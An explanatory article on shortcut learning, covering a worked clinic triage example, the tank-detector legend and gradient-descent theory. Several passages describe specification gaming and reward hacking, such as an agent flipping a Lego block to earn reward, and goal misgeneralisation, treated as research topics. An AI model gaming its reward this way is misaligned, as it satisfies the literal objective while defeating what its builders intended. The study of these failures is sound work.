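# When an AI system solves an easier proxy task instead of the intended one

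## What it means to solve an easier task than the one intended

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that gives the right answers on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, because it doesn't perform the task the system's builders intended. A standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so it learned to rely on the grass. Researchers have described similar failures in systems that read X-rays, answer questions about texts, sort job applications and play computer games. They have also used several names for the problem, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*,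 grouped these cases under the term "shortcut" and argued that they are symptoms of a single underlying problem.

A system that depends on a shortcut can score very well on its builders' usual test, so the shortcut often goes unnoticed until the system is used on new data.

### Training from labelled examples

Supervised training, the method behind most classifiers, starts from a collection of examples. Each example has an input, such as a photograph or the text of a patient's file, and a label, the recorded answer the system should reproduce, such as "cow" or "needs urgent review". The system is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For each input it outputs a prediction, usually as a probability. A second function, the loss, compares the prediction with the label and returns a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Cross-entropy, the most common loss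 for classification, is about 0.1 when the system gives the correct label a probability of 90% and about 2.3 when it gives it 10%. An optimising procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times.

Written out, training searches for a function f that makes the following quantity small:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ is its label. The expression contains only the inputs, the labels and a way of comparing guesses with labels. The words "patient", "urgent" and "need" do not appear in it. The optimiser receives the labels without the builders' knowledge of what they stand for. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes machine learning systems as designed to learn patterns and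 associations from data. Any pattern that lowers the average loss counts as an improvement. Two functions that give the same outputs on every training example have the same average loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. Which one training produces then depends on other things, such as the design of the network and the optimiser.

Before training a system, its builders set aside a random part of the collection, and afterwards they measure how well the system does on these unseen examples. This held-out test guards against a system that has merely memorised its training examples. Because the split is random, both parts of the collection share the same regularities, which makes the comparison fair but prevents the test from revealing when a system relies on one of those regularities instead of doing the intended task. If nine in ten cows stand on grass in the training part, about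 nine in ten will stand on grass in the part set aside, and a system that detects grass instead of cows will do equally well on both.

Statisticians call such a test set "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Catching the grass detector requires a shifted test, which uses data where the link between the cue (grass) and the label differs from the link in the training data. Researchers often call such data "out-of-distribution".

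### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by placing them among all the rules a system might have learned. They illustrate this with a small experiment in which a network learns to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars.

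The outermost set contains every possible decision rule, including useless ones. The rule "answer 'star' whenever the picture contains a white pixel" belongs only to this set, because the moons contain white pixels too.

A subset of the possible rules fits the training data. Some of these rules fit only because they depend on peculiarities of individual training pictures. They fail on the held-out test, and practitioners call this overfitting.

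The third set contains the rules that also pass the held-out test. In the star-and-moon case, it includes at least three very different rules. One classifies by shape, another by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller, and a third by position. As long as all the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, test scores can't distinguish these rules.

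The innermost set holds the intended rule, which for most people would be the one based on shape. This rule still works when the objects change place or size. The shortcuts are the rules in the third set but outside the innermost one.

A simple three-layer network trained on these pictures learned the rule based on position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing once the layout no longer indicated the answer. Neither "top" nor "right" alone separates stars from moons in this layout, so the network had to combine two facts about position. The position rule was easier for this particular kind of network, in which every pixel feeds separately into the next layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

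Nothing in the pictures makes shape the correct basis for the answer and position the incorrect one. The paper acknowledges that the intended solution depends on the observer, and that a network could not infer from the training data which of the two its builders wanted. Someone who needed a detector of diagonal layouts would consider the same network a success. Shifted tests are also limited, because each exposes only the cues that it varies. Randomising the size of the objects defeats the rule that counts white pixels but not the rule based on position, so a system that passes one shifted test may still depend on a cue that nobody thought to vary.

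### A worked example

Position predicts the label perfectly in the stars and moons example, but in practice the cue is usually imperfect. Suppose a clinic wants software to pick out the patients who need urgent review. The numbers here are invented, but the set-up follows a story that people in the field tell about a similar system. The clinic has 1,000 case files, and experienced clinicians have correctly marked 200 of them as needing review. Ill patients tend to have thick files because every visit, test and referral adds pages. Training on these files produces the rule "flag any file over 20 pages".

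Of the 200 patients who need review, 170 have files over 20 pages, and so do 80 of the other 800. The rule therefore correctly flags 170 patients and correctly leaves out 720, so its accuracy is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. Accuracy can make a system look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other (software that flagged nobody would score 80% here), so medical studies usually report other figures as well. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing review that the system flags, here 170 out of 200, or 85%. Specificity is the share of the remaining patients that it does not flag, here 720 out of 800, or 90%.

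The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen patient in need above a randomly chosen patient not in need, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The page rule ranks the pair correctly when the patient in need has a long file and the other patient has a short one, which happens with probability 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. The patients tie when both files are long or both are short, which happens with probability 0.085 + 0.135 = 0.22. The AUC is therefore 0.765 + 0.22/2 = 0.875.

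These figures are respectable, and a held-out test would confirm them. If the clinic set aside 200 files at random, 40 of them for patients in need, the rule would correctly flag about 34 of the 40 and wrongly flag about 16 of the other 160, allowing for chance.

A second clinic then installs the software. The clinic scans old paper records into its system, so half of its files are more than 20 pages long, regardless of the patient's need.

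| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in need with long files | 170 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Other patients with long files | 80 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.5 |

At the second clinic the software does no better than chance, although its rule is unchanged. Its sensitivity and specificity here depend on the filing habits of whoever uses it as well as on the software itself. At a clinic where long files belonged mainly to stable, long-standing patients, so that 20% of the patients in need had long files against 60% of the rest, the AUC would be 0.3, which is worse than chance.

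The first clinic also has a problem, which its overall figures hide. The 30 patients the rule misses are all first-time visitors, whose files are short because nobody has had reason to write much about them yet. No first-time visitor has a file over 20 pages, so the rule's sensitivity is zero among first-time visitors in need, compared with 100% among returning patients in need. The reported 85% is the weighted average of these two numbers.

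Unlike the shortcut in the stars and moons example, the page rule does not fit its training data perfectly. It gets 110 of the 1,000 files wrong. The collection includes the clinicians' labels for those files, so training had some evidence against the rule, and each error added to the loss. A rule can still count as a shortcut if it does well on average, both on the training data and on the held-out test.

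### Overfitting, proxy labels and exploited rewards

Several other failures resemble this one closely enough that people often run them together, and they call for different remedies.

The system at the first clinic would have overfit if it had learned the file numbers of the 200 patients in need. It would then have scored perfectly on the training files and no better than chance on the held-out files. Held-out tests are designed to reveal this gap. A system that learns a shortcut scores about as well on the held-out files as on the training files, and its score drops only when it is tested on shifted data.

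When a proxy label is badly chosen, the fault is in the labels themselves. Builders often cannot record what they care about, so they record something else, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's need for it. A system that predicted such a label perfectly would still fail at the intended task, and more data of the same kind would not help. In the worked example, the labels were right, but the rule the system used to predict them was at fault. The two problems can occur together, and a test at another site will not necessarily separate them. If the other site records the same faulty label, the system may score well there and be wrong in the same way.

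The third related concept comes from reinforcement learning, in which training makes a system (an "agent") more likely to repeat actions that earned a higher numerical reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking is hard, and the agent earned its reward by flipping the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. They call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

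Flipping the block was wrong from the start, and anyone who watched the agent during training could have seen that no block stood on another, even as it earned reward. The page rule's failure isn't visible at the first clinic, because most of the patients it flags there do need review. Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless count exploited rewards, often called "reward hacking", as a form of shortcut learning in agents, because reward functions, like datasets, tend to contain unexpected easy routes. But the two failures become visible at different times, which affects who can catch them.

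### A fault of specification or of generalisation?

Some writers treat exploited rewards as a kind of shortcut, while others do the reverse. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a public list of specification gaming examples that has become a common reference. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* reported on the list in November 2018, and its examples included two classifiers that were not agents. One was supposed to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms but had learned that the two kinds arrived in alternating order. The other was supposed to judge whether skin lesions were malignant but had associated cancer with the rulers that appeared in some of the photographs.

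A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, with entries dated as late as 2021, still includes the mushroom example. It also includes an image classifier that inferred the labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive. It omits the ruler example and has a link at the top to a separate list of "goal misgeneralisation" examples. The copy contains no explanation for the omission, which therefore may not reflect a considered judgment about the ruler case.

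The newer term's definition seems to classify such cases the opposite way. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) use the term for a system whose capabilities carry over to new situations but whose goal does not carry over as desired. They stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct. In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert in the same environment does this, and the agent earns reward by following it. The researchers then replace the expert with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent follows it just as skilfully, collecting negative reward. The agent fails, even though the reward is correct throughout, because following the expert and visiting the spheres in the right order had coincided in training.

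This has the same structure as the page rule, but with an agent instead of a classifier. A companion post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, says the phenomenon can arise in any learning system, not just in reinforcement learning. It describes the core of the problem as a goal that correlated with the intended one during training but diverges from it later.

It is less clear whether a classifier has a "goal" in this sense. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reports early experiments on the subject, compares the problem to supervised models' use of unreliable features, but adds that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning. We can watch an agent travel competently to the wrong place. But when the case-file software fails at the second clinic, we could say either that it has lost the ability to pick out urgent patients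 or that it is still counting pages flawlessly, and we can't determine by observation which description is right.

The larger disagreement is about how much the word "specification" covers. Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook*, a set of exercises from Google DeepMind, includes a table for telling failures apart. According to the table, specification gaming involves "incorrect training data" and goal misgeneralisation does not. If "incorrect" means wrongly labelled, the case-file software is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because all of the clinic's labels were right. But the clinic's collection was also unrepresentative, because length and need were much more closely linked there than they are elsewhere. If that makes the data "incorrect", the table would classify the software's failure as specification gaming.

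In a 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues had used "task specification" more broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the design of the reward. In that sense, whoever decided to train on the files of a single clinic misspecified the task. Krakovna is also an author of the workbook, so the difference is better understood as a variation in usage than as a dispute between groups of researchers.

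Both usages have merit. The broad one holds builders responsible for their choice of data, whereas calling the problem a failure to generalise can make a careless choice look like a defect of the algorithm. Applied strictly, though, the broad usage covers nearly every case. Even the agent that followed the wrong expert would be an example of misspecification, since the researchers chose a training environment in which the expert was always right, and little would remain for the newer term to describe. The narrow usage is more informative about remedies, because it separates cases where someone has to correct the labels or rewards from cases where these are already right and the builders need examples in which the cue doesn't match the label.

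*More examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes a way to classify hard cases, using the example of InstructGPT, a language model that learned to follow instructions from people's ratings of its answers. Its builders wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would explain in detail how to rob a grocery store. The raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so such answers may have earned high ratings. The post suggests asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the failure is one of generalisation; if not, it is specification gaming.

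For the case files, the matching question is what label the clinicians would have given to a short file from a patient who needed review. The collection holds 30 such files, all correctly labelled, so the failure is one of generalisation. The same is true of the mushroom example, which is on the wrong list by this test, because a poisonous mushroom shown out of order would still have been labelled "poisonous". According to the post, such questions will become harder to settle as systems grow more complicated, because it will be harder to reconstruct what the raters rewarded and what they would have rewarded. The word "shortcut" is useful because it leaves the question open. It describes a rule and the conditions under which the rule fails, and both can be established without first agreeing on who was at fault.

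### When a correlated cue is a fault

A system need not avoid cues that merely correlate with the label. Doctors routinely use fever as a sign of infection, even though the fever is not the infection itself. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many opportunities for shortcuts arise from natural relationships, and that people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. A cow detector that depends on grass may work well for a farmer if the camera never leaves the pasture. A correlated cue becomes a fault in either of two circumstances.

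Saying that a system solved an easier task can mean that the link between cue and label will not hold where people use the system. The link between file length and the label fails at the second clinic but holds at the first, as long as the first clinic keeps its records the same way. The judgment therefore applies to a system in a particular place, and a change in record-keeping can reverse it even if the software stays the same. Tests on shifted data, and on data from institutions that contributed nothing to training, give direct evidence of whether the link holds.

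The other circumstance is that users already know what the cue indicates. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes networks that were meant to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and used chest tubes as a shortcut. Doctors insert such a tube to treat a collapsed lung, so by the time it shows up on an X-ray, somebody has usually made the diagnosis. The link between tube and condition may well hold at every hospital, so a network that depends on it could pass many external tests and still fail to help the patients who matter most, those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed.

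File length has the same weakness even at the clinic where it predicts so well. A file is thick because clinicians have already given the patient a lot of attention, and the rule misses the 30 patients about whom the staff had most to learn. Nobody could discover this from accuracy across all patients, however many clinics took part. Someone has to ask how the cue got into the record, and whether it was there before or after a person made the judgement that the software is supposed to assist.

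## Stories about shortcuts and what their sources show

The worked example comes from a story about a supposedly real system for identifying urgent patients. The system did well, but then someone noticed that it was using the length of patients' files to pick them out.

Stories like this are the weakest kind of evidence about shortcuts. A story can pass through many tellers before anyone writes it down, and any of them can unknowingly drop a doubt or add a detail. Its value as evidence depends largely on whether it can be traced to someone who was there.

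### The case-file story

Nobody seems to have published a first-hand account of the case-file system, and the story comes without a hospital, a date or a developer's name. One plausible origin is Janelle Shane, a research scientist who writes about the odd behaviour of AI systems. One of her principles in *The Weird World of AI*, an extract from her 2019 book, is that AI "will take the path of least resistance". In her lecture in G-Research's *The Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane (Talk and Q&A)* (2023), she describes systems that solve an easier problem than the one people meant to set. But she doesn't tell the case-file story in that lecture or in two interviews about the book, Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil* and Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019).

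The lecture does include a similar story. A model that was supposed to predict strokes picked out accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies as signs of risk. According to Shane, the data recorded only the strokes that doctors had detected, so the model was predicting who had access to healthcare. As with the thick files, the predictions relied on past medical attention. But the stroke model's problem is a proxy label, because the data counted an undiagnosed stroke as no stroke.

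Lists of AI failures are less independent of one another than they seem. Krakovna explains in her post *Specification gaming examples in AI* that she compiled her master list from several existing ones, so a story that appears in two lists may still have only one source. The kinds of sources also vary widely. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the mushroom classifier comes from a 2015 journal article, while the entry on a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, where it had no bumper sensors, is based on a tweet by its owner. For the classifier that inferred labels from the position of files on a hard drive, Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a long investigation of such stories, gives only a link to the discussion site Hacker News.

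The case-file story is best treated as an illustration unless a source turns up. Researchers have measured how text length influences other systems, and those measurements do not depend on whether this story is true.

### The tank detector

The best-known story of this kind is about the US Army. In a common version, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a neural network on half of each set. The network classified all the remaining photographs correctly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

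The story would be an ideal example of a shortcut that passes a held-out test and fails a shifted one. But Branwen collected about two dozen versions and found that almost every detail varies. The table below includes versions told by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the textbook writers Gordon Rugg and Blay Whitby, a lecturer at Rice University, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

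| Teller | Intended task | What the network had learned | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Find tanks in woods | Sun meant tanks, cloud meant none | Researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Tell friendly tanks from enemy ones | Friendly tanks had flattering photographs, enemy tanks had fuzzy ones | Unmanned tanks fired at nothing or at everything |
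| Rugg, 2007 | Tell NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact ones | Arizona sunshine against grey winter days | A demonstration for the military went wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Find camouflaged tanks in forest | Cloud meant tanks, sun meant none | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
| Minsky, 2011 | Find camouflaged tanks in forest | One roll of film had come out darker | Somebody noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | Find tanks on an army range | Morning shadows meant tanks, afternoon shadows meant none | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

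Some people who told the story, including Yudkowsky and Whitby, warned that it might not be true. One man told Branwen's readers that in 1984 he had heard a version about pigeons. In a few versions, the network fails its first test on new photographs, which would suggest overfitting rather than a shortcut.

The oldest printed version in the collection is the 1992 article by the Dreyfus brothers, who introduced the story as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in almost the same words in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, also from 1992. As Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), neither text cites a source, and the book leaves out the word "legend", so it presents the story as fact.

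The story may have started with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that it came from him. About fifty years earlier, Fredkin had heard a speaker in Los Angeles explain how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Afterwards he stood up and said the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. In the email, Fredkin does not mention anyone testing the idea.

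Branwen connects this talk to Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step, the Laplacian, that compares each point in a picture with its neighbours and so removes overall brightness. If the recogniser used that step, it may not have been able to use the shortcut Fredkin suspected. In this reconstruction, people in the audience repeated Fredkin's question until it was treated as fact, and secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from correcting them.

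This is plausible, but Branwen inferred the connection between the two recollections. Fredkin did not name the speaker. He remembered a "random net" that someone had trained, whereas Kanal described a layered design whose weights his team had estimated by statistical methods. Secrecy would also have hidden a real failure as effectively as it hid a success. A stronger objection to the story, whoever gave the talk, is that no version names a project in which somebody checked the weather explanation and found it correct. Kaufman adds that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none of them has come forward to say what happened.

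The story is nevertheless listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, as an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". *Report 422*, which belongs to that incident, is an excerpt from Branwen's article and has the words "Urban Legend" in its title.

### Cases with a named witness

Machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich described a failure in one of his own projects in a statement that Branwen reproduces. His team wanted a classifier to distinguish 54 classes of insect. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed them one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so each class had its own pattern of bubbles. The classifier did surprisingly well. The team then made a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and found that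 the classifier relied on the bubbles instead of the insects.

Dietterich's account is much better evidence than the tank story. He was there, he explains how the cue got into the photographs, and his team looked for a cause instead of guessing at one. His account doesn't say how well the classifier did on specimens photographed in random order, which would show how much of its score came from the bubbles. He already knew the tank story, but that didn't prevent the mistake. He concluded that researchers should randomise the order of their work even when they don't know what might go wrong.

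Minsky was also a witness, though his case is less well documented. In a 2011 recording, he described a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron, an early, simple neural network, to distinguish the sheet music of Bach's chorales from that of chorales by conservatory students. Looking through the pages, Minsky noticed that one set had single whole notes in a bottom corner where the other usually had four quarter notes. (He first says the left corner, then the right.) He told his friend, who went through the data and agreed that the perceptron was using this difference. Minsky does not name the friend or explain how the friend confirmed it. He then tells the tank story in the same recording, without naming the institution or anyone involved.

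The story of the skin-cancer classifier that looked for rulers has a real source, but that source makes a smaller claim than most retellings. *AI and the ruler*, a blog post (Alex, 2023), traces the story to an October 2018 article in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. The article reported that the researchers' algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and that images with rulers were in fact more likely to be malignant in their dataset. In an interview, members of the research team explained that dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them.

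The source describes a tendency, but in the retelling that Alex set out to check, the ruler has become the most influential thing in the picture. Shane told Gizmodo that the algorithm was looking for rulers instead of tumours, and the introduction to her Science Friday interview included the claim that tumours "always" have a ruler next to them. Branwen points out that these accounts don't fit well with the classifier's good results on independent test sets, and doubts that relying on rulers would do harm in practice, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring worrying lesions. But rulers have the same weakness as the chest tubes on X-rays, because a classifier that relied on rulers would be least useful for the lesions that nobody had thought to measure.

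In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from dogs by detecting snow, using training pictures in which the wolves stood on snow. The popular version of this story wrongly presents the fault as an accident. The researchers wanted to test LIME, their method for explaining a classifier's outputs, and see whether people would spot the problem. After seeing the explanations, almost all the participants did, and their trust in the classifier fell substantially. The experiment is evidence about how people respond to explanations, but it can't show that networks trained in the ordinary way tend to rely on snow.

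### Does the tank story exaggerate the danger?

Branwen accepts that biased data can mislead a classifier but argues that it rarely ruins a system in use. If the problem were both serious and common, people could point to many deployed systems that it had made useless and would not need to repeat a fiction from fifty years ago.

Part of the argument is that engineers in 2017 commonly standardised the brightness of images before training, and randomly altered their colour, position and lighting to make those properties less useful as cues. They also tended to start from a network that had already learned from a million varied photographs. Routine diagnostics would have revealed a network that measured only brightness. Most of the real cases in Branwen's collection were discovered early. In a 2017 competition to identify fish, for example, one entrant's network could predict the species from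 the boat on which the picture was taken, and it failed on the organisers' validation pictures.

Branwen cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained classifiers on one collection of images and tested them on another. Accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36% when a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection was tested on pictures from the PASCAL collection. Branwen rightly stresses that no classifier fell to nearly zero, so all of them had learned something that carried over. That is a low standard, though, because the car classifier still lost more than a third of its accuracy, and a loss that large would matter a great deal in a hospital.

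Branwen argues that the problem of biased data limits itself. When a system in use makes an error because of biased data, the error becomes a new example that contradicts the bias, and the next round of training can use it. But a badly chosen reward does more damage as the system gets better at pursuing it, and no amount of data will fix the reward. Branwen would therefore prefer people to worry about rewards.

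However, an error leads to a correction only if somebody notices it. At the first clinic, staff who review the flagged patients will soon discover the 80 who were not in need, and can add them to the training data. The 30 patients in need whom the software missed may go home without anyone recording a mistake. If the clinic then treats "not flagged" as "not urgent", its new data will wrongly confirm the rule. Branwen's argument is therefore strongest where the right answer always becomes known, as when a photo app misnames a face, and weakest where people use the system to decide which cases to investigate.

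Published studies of shortcuts are easy to find, and the website *Medical AI Is Going Just Great* collects them for medical imaging. But these are mostly studies of research models, and Branwen asked about systems in use. Answering the question would take the kind of trial that Branwen suggests for a skin-cancer system that reacts to doctors' ink marks. Researchers would use the system in various hospitals, follow up every case until it was clear whether the lesion was malignant, and compare the results with those from development. The follow-up would have to include the patients whom the system cleared. To learn how common such failures are, researchers would also have to choose the systems before knowing how they had performed.

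People contribute failures that surprised or amused them to collections of anecdotes, but they don't submit systems that worked as intended, such as a classifier that recognised insects by the insects' own features. Dietterich's account shows that a capable team can build a system that solves the wrong problem, but we could not tell from even a hundred such accounts whether this happens to one project in five or one in five thousand.

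Many anecdotes also leave the cause open. Fredkin may have been right that one picture was brighter than the other, but the network could still have been detecting tanks. Shane checked the cause in one case with a simple test, which she describes in the G-Research lecture. She gave an image-captioning program a holiday photograph of sheep in Scotland, then erased every sheep and ran it again. The caption still mentioned sheep, so the landscape alone was enough to produce it. The dermatologists' remark about rulers isn't supported by a similar test. Lesions that doctors measure may look worse, in which case a classifier that ignored rulers would still call those images malignant more often. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to show the classifier the same lesion with and without the ruler.

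## Why training favours the easier cue: the theory

The shortcuts in the anecdotes could be occasional accidents, but there are two theoretical reasons to expect that training tends to produce them. Sometimes the shortcut is the best rule for the training data, so any method that fits the data well will find it. In other cases the intended rule fits the data better, but the model learns the shortcut first and is slow to replace it. Both cases can be worked out by hand for a model with two inputs.

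### When the shortcut is the best rule for the data

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a clinic's patients need urgent review and the software receives two facts about each patient. One is a symptom that bears on urgency and agrees with the label 80% of the time. The other is the length of the file, which agrees with the label 90% of the time. The two are independent given the label, so among urgent patients, for example, long files are equally common with and without the symptom.

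Code each fact as +1 if it points to urgency and −1 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the best way to combine them:

score = ln(0.8/0.2) × symptom + ln(0.9/0.1) × length = 1.39 × symptom + 2.20 × length

The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient is urgent, so a positive score means "urgent". Because 2.20 is larger than 1.39, the rule follows file length whenever the two facts conflict. The symptom affects only the rule's confidence, which is 97% when the two facts agree and 69% when they conflict.

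The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients at this clinic and to 1,000 at another clinic where file length is unrelated to urgency.

| Which fact agrees with the label | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 400 |
| Only file length | 180 | 100 |
| Only the symptom | 80 | 400 |
| Neither | 20 | 100 |
| **Correct if the rule follows length** | **900** | **500** |
| **Correct if the rule follows the symptom** | **800** | **800** |

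The shortcut is ten percentage points more accurate than the symptom at the first clinic and thirty points less accurate at the second. Average loss follows the same pattern. At the first clinic it is 0.25 for the combined rule and 0.50 for the best rule that uses only the symptom, so giving up file length would double the loss that the optimiser minimises. At the second clinic the combined rule is often confident and wrong, so its loss rises to 0.88. Software that gave every patient a probability of 50% would have a lower loss, 0.69.

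The training worked correctly here. More files from the first clinic would only bring the weights closer to 1.39 and 2.20. A more predictive symptom would help. If it agreed with the label 95% of the time, its weight would be 2.94, and the rule would follow it instead of file length.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structural failure" for cases where the rule that scores best on the training distribution has to include the misleading cue. Its example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The surgeons may have known things that the image did not show, and if so, the ink carried information the network could not get any other way.

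*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on predicting which algorithm will perform best on a problem, uses the same idea to define spurious features. A feature is spurious if, in training but not in use, it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides. File length fits this definition. But if the symptom predicted the label perfectly, file length would add no information even in training, so the definition would not cover it, although a model could still come to rely on it.

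### When gradient descent learns the cue first

Training usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient, a measure of how steeply the loss changes with that weight.

Take logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. Both weights start at zero. This time the symptom is perfect: it is +1 for every urgent patient and −1 for every other. The cue is +5 or −5 and points the right way in 90% of cases. At the start, the model gives every patient a probability of 50%, and the size of each gradient is half the average of label times input:

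symptom: ½ × 1 = 0.5

cue: ½ × (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5) = 2.0

The cue's weight therefore grows four times as fast. Each unit of that weight also adds five times as much to the output, because the cue is five times as large. Together, these make the cue's contribution to the output grow 20 times as fast as the symptom's (2.0 × 5 = 10, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5).

With a step size of 0.01, the cue contributes more than 1 to the output within 20 steps. Its contribution levels off near 2 at around step 150, when the symptom still contributes only about 0.3. By then the model is right and fairly confident about the 90% of patients for whom the cue is correct, so each adds little to the loss. About two-thirds of the remaining loss comes from the 10% for whom the cue is wrong.

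Those patients push the cue's weight down and the symptom's weight up, but they are few. The other 90% supplied most of the gradient on the symptom's weight at the start, but they now supply less than a fifth of what they did then. As a result, the symptom's weight grows at about a third of its original speed. Its contribution overtakes the cue's only after roughly 1,000 steps, when both are about 1.4, and from then on the model classifies every training case correctly. If training stops earlier, the model follows the cue whenever the two conflict. It then scores 90% on a held-out test and 50% on a test where the cue is uninformative, although using the symptom alone would have scored 100% on both.

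The cue's head start comes entirely from its size. If its size were 1 instead of 5, its contribution would grow more slowly than the symptom's from the first step. If the cue were right in every training case, there would be no exceptions to correct it, and its contribution would stay 25 times as large as the symptom's however long training went on.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed this setting, with a perfect feature and a two-valued cue, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They proved that the ratio of the cue's contribution to the perfect feature's falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. In their exact solution for a slightly different loss, the exponential, a cue of size 1 that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 0.26 when t is 100 and 0.13 when t is 10,000, so training for a hundred times as long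 only halves the ratio.

They also looked for the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of every image in a set, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it, then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every contradicting one. Duplication adds no new images, so only the frequencies changed. Even so, networks trained on the unbalanced set were less robust when the cue changed than networks trained on the balanced one.

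### Simple features and complex ones

In these calculations the cue and the symptom are equally simple, since a single threshold on either one separates the classes. The intended feature is often more complicated. Researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules, and many have credited it with neural networks' good performance on held-out tests. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, examined its costs. (Harshay Shah, the first author, is not the Shah who wrote about goal misgeneralisation.)

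They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature with high values for one class and low values for the other needs one piece. In their more complex features, the classes alternate in bands along a line, so five bands need four pieces.

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The data contain a one-piece feature and a three-band feature, each of which determines the label perfectly, and many noise inputs. With high probability, a few training steps bring the test error close to zero but barely move the weights on the three-band feature from their random starting values. The proof assumes a particular loss, a particular small random initialization, and that only the first layer is trained.

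Shah and colleagues trained several types of network and then randomly shuffled one group of features at a time. Shuffling all the complex features left the outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the single simple one reduced performance to chance. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. In an image test, they joined a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car and a handwritten 1 to a picture of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only those pictures.

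In another experiment, the simple feature was only 95% accurate and each complex one was 100% accurate. The small networks could learn the complex features perfectly when the simple one was absent. When it was present, they relied on it alone and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98% and almost 100% on their training data, which suggests that they memorised the exceptions. A flexible network can remove the remaining loss without learning the intended feature, whereas the two-input model above can fit the exceptions only by using the symptom.

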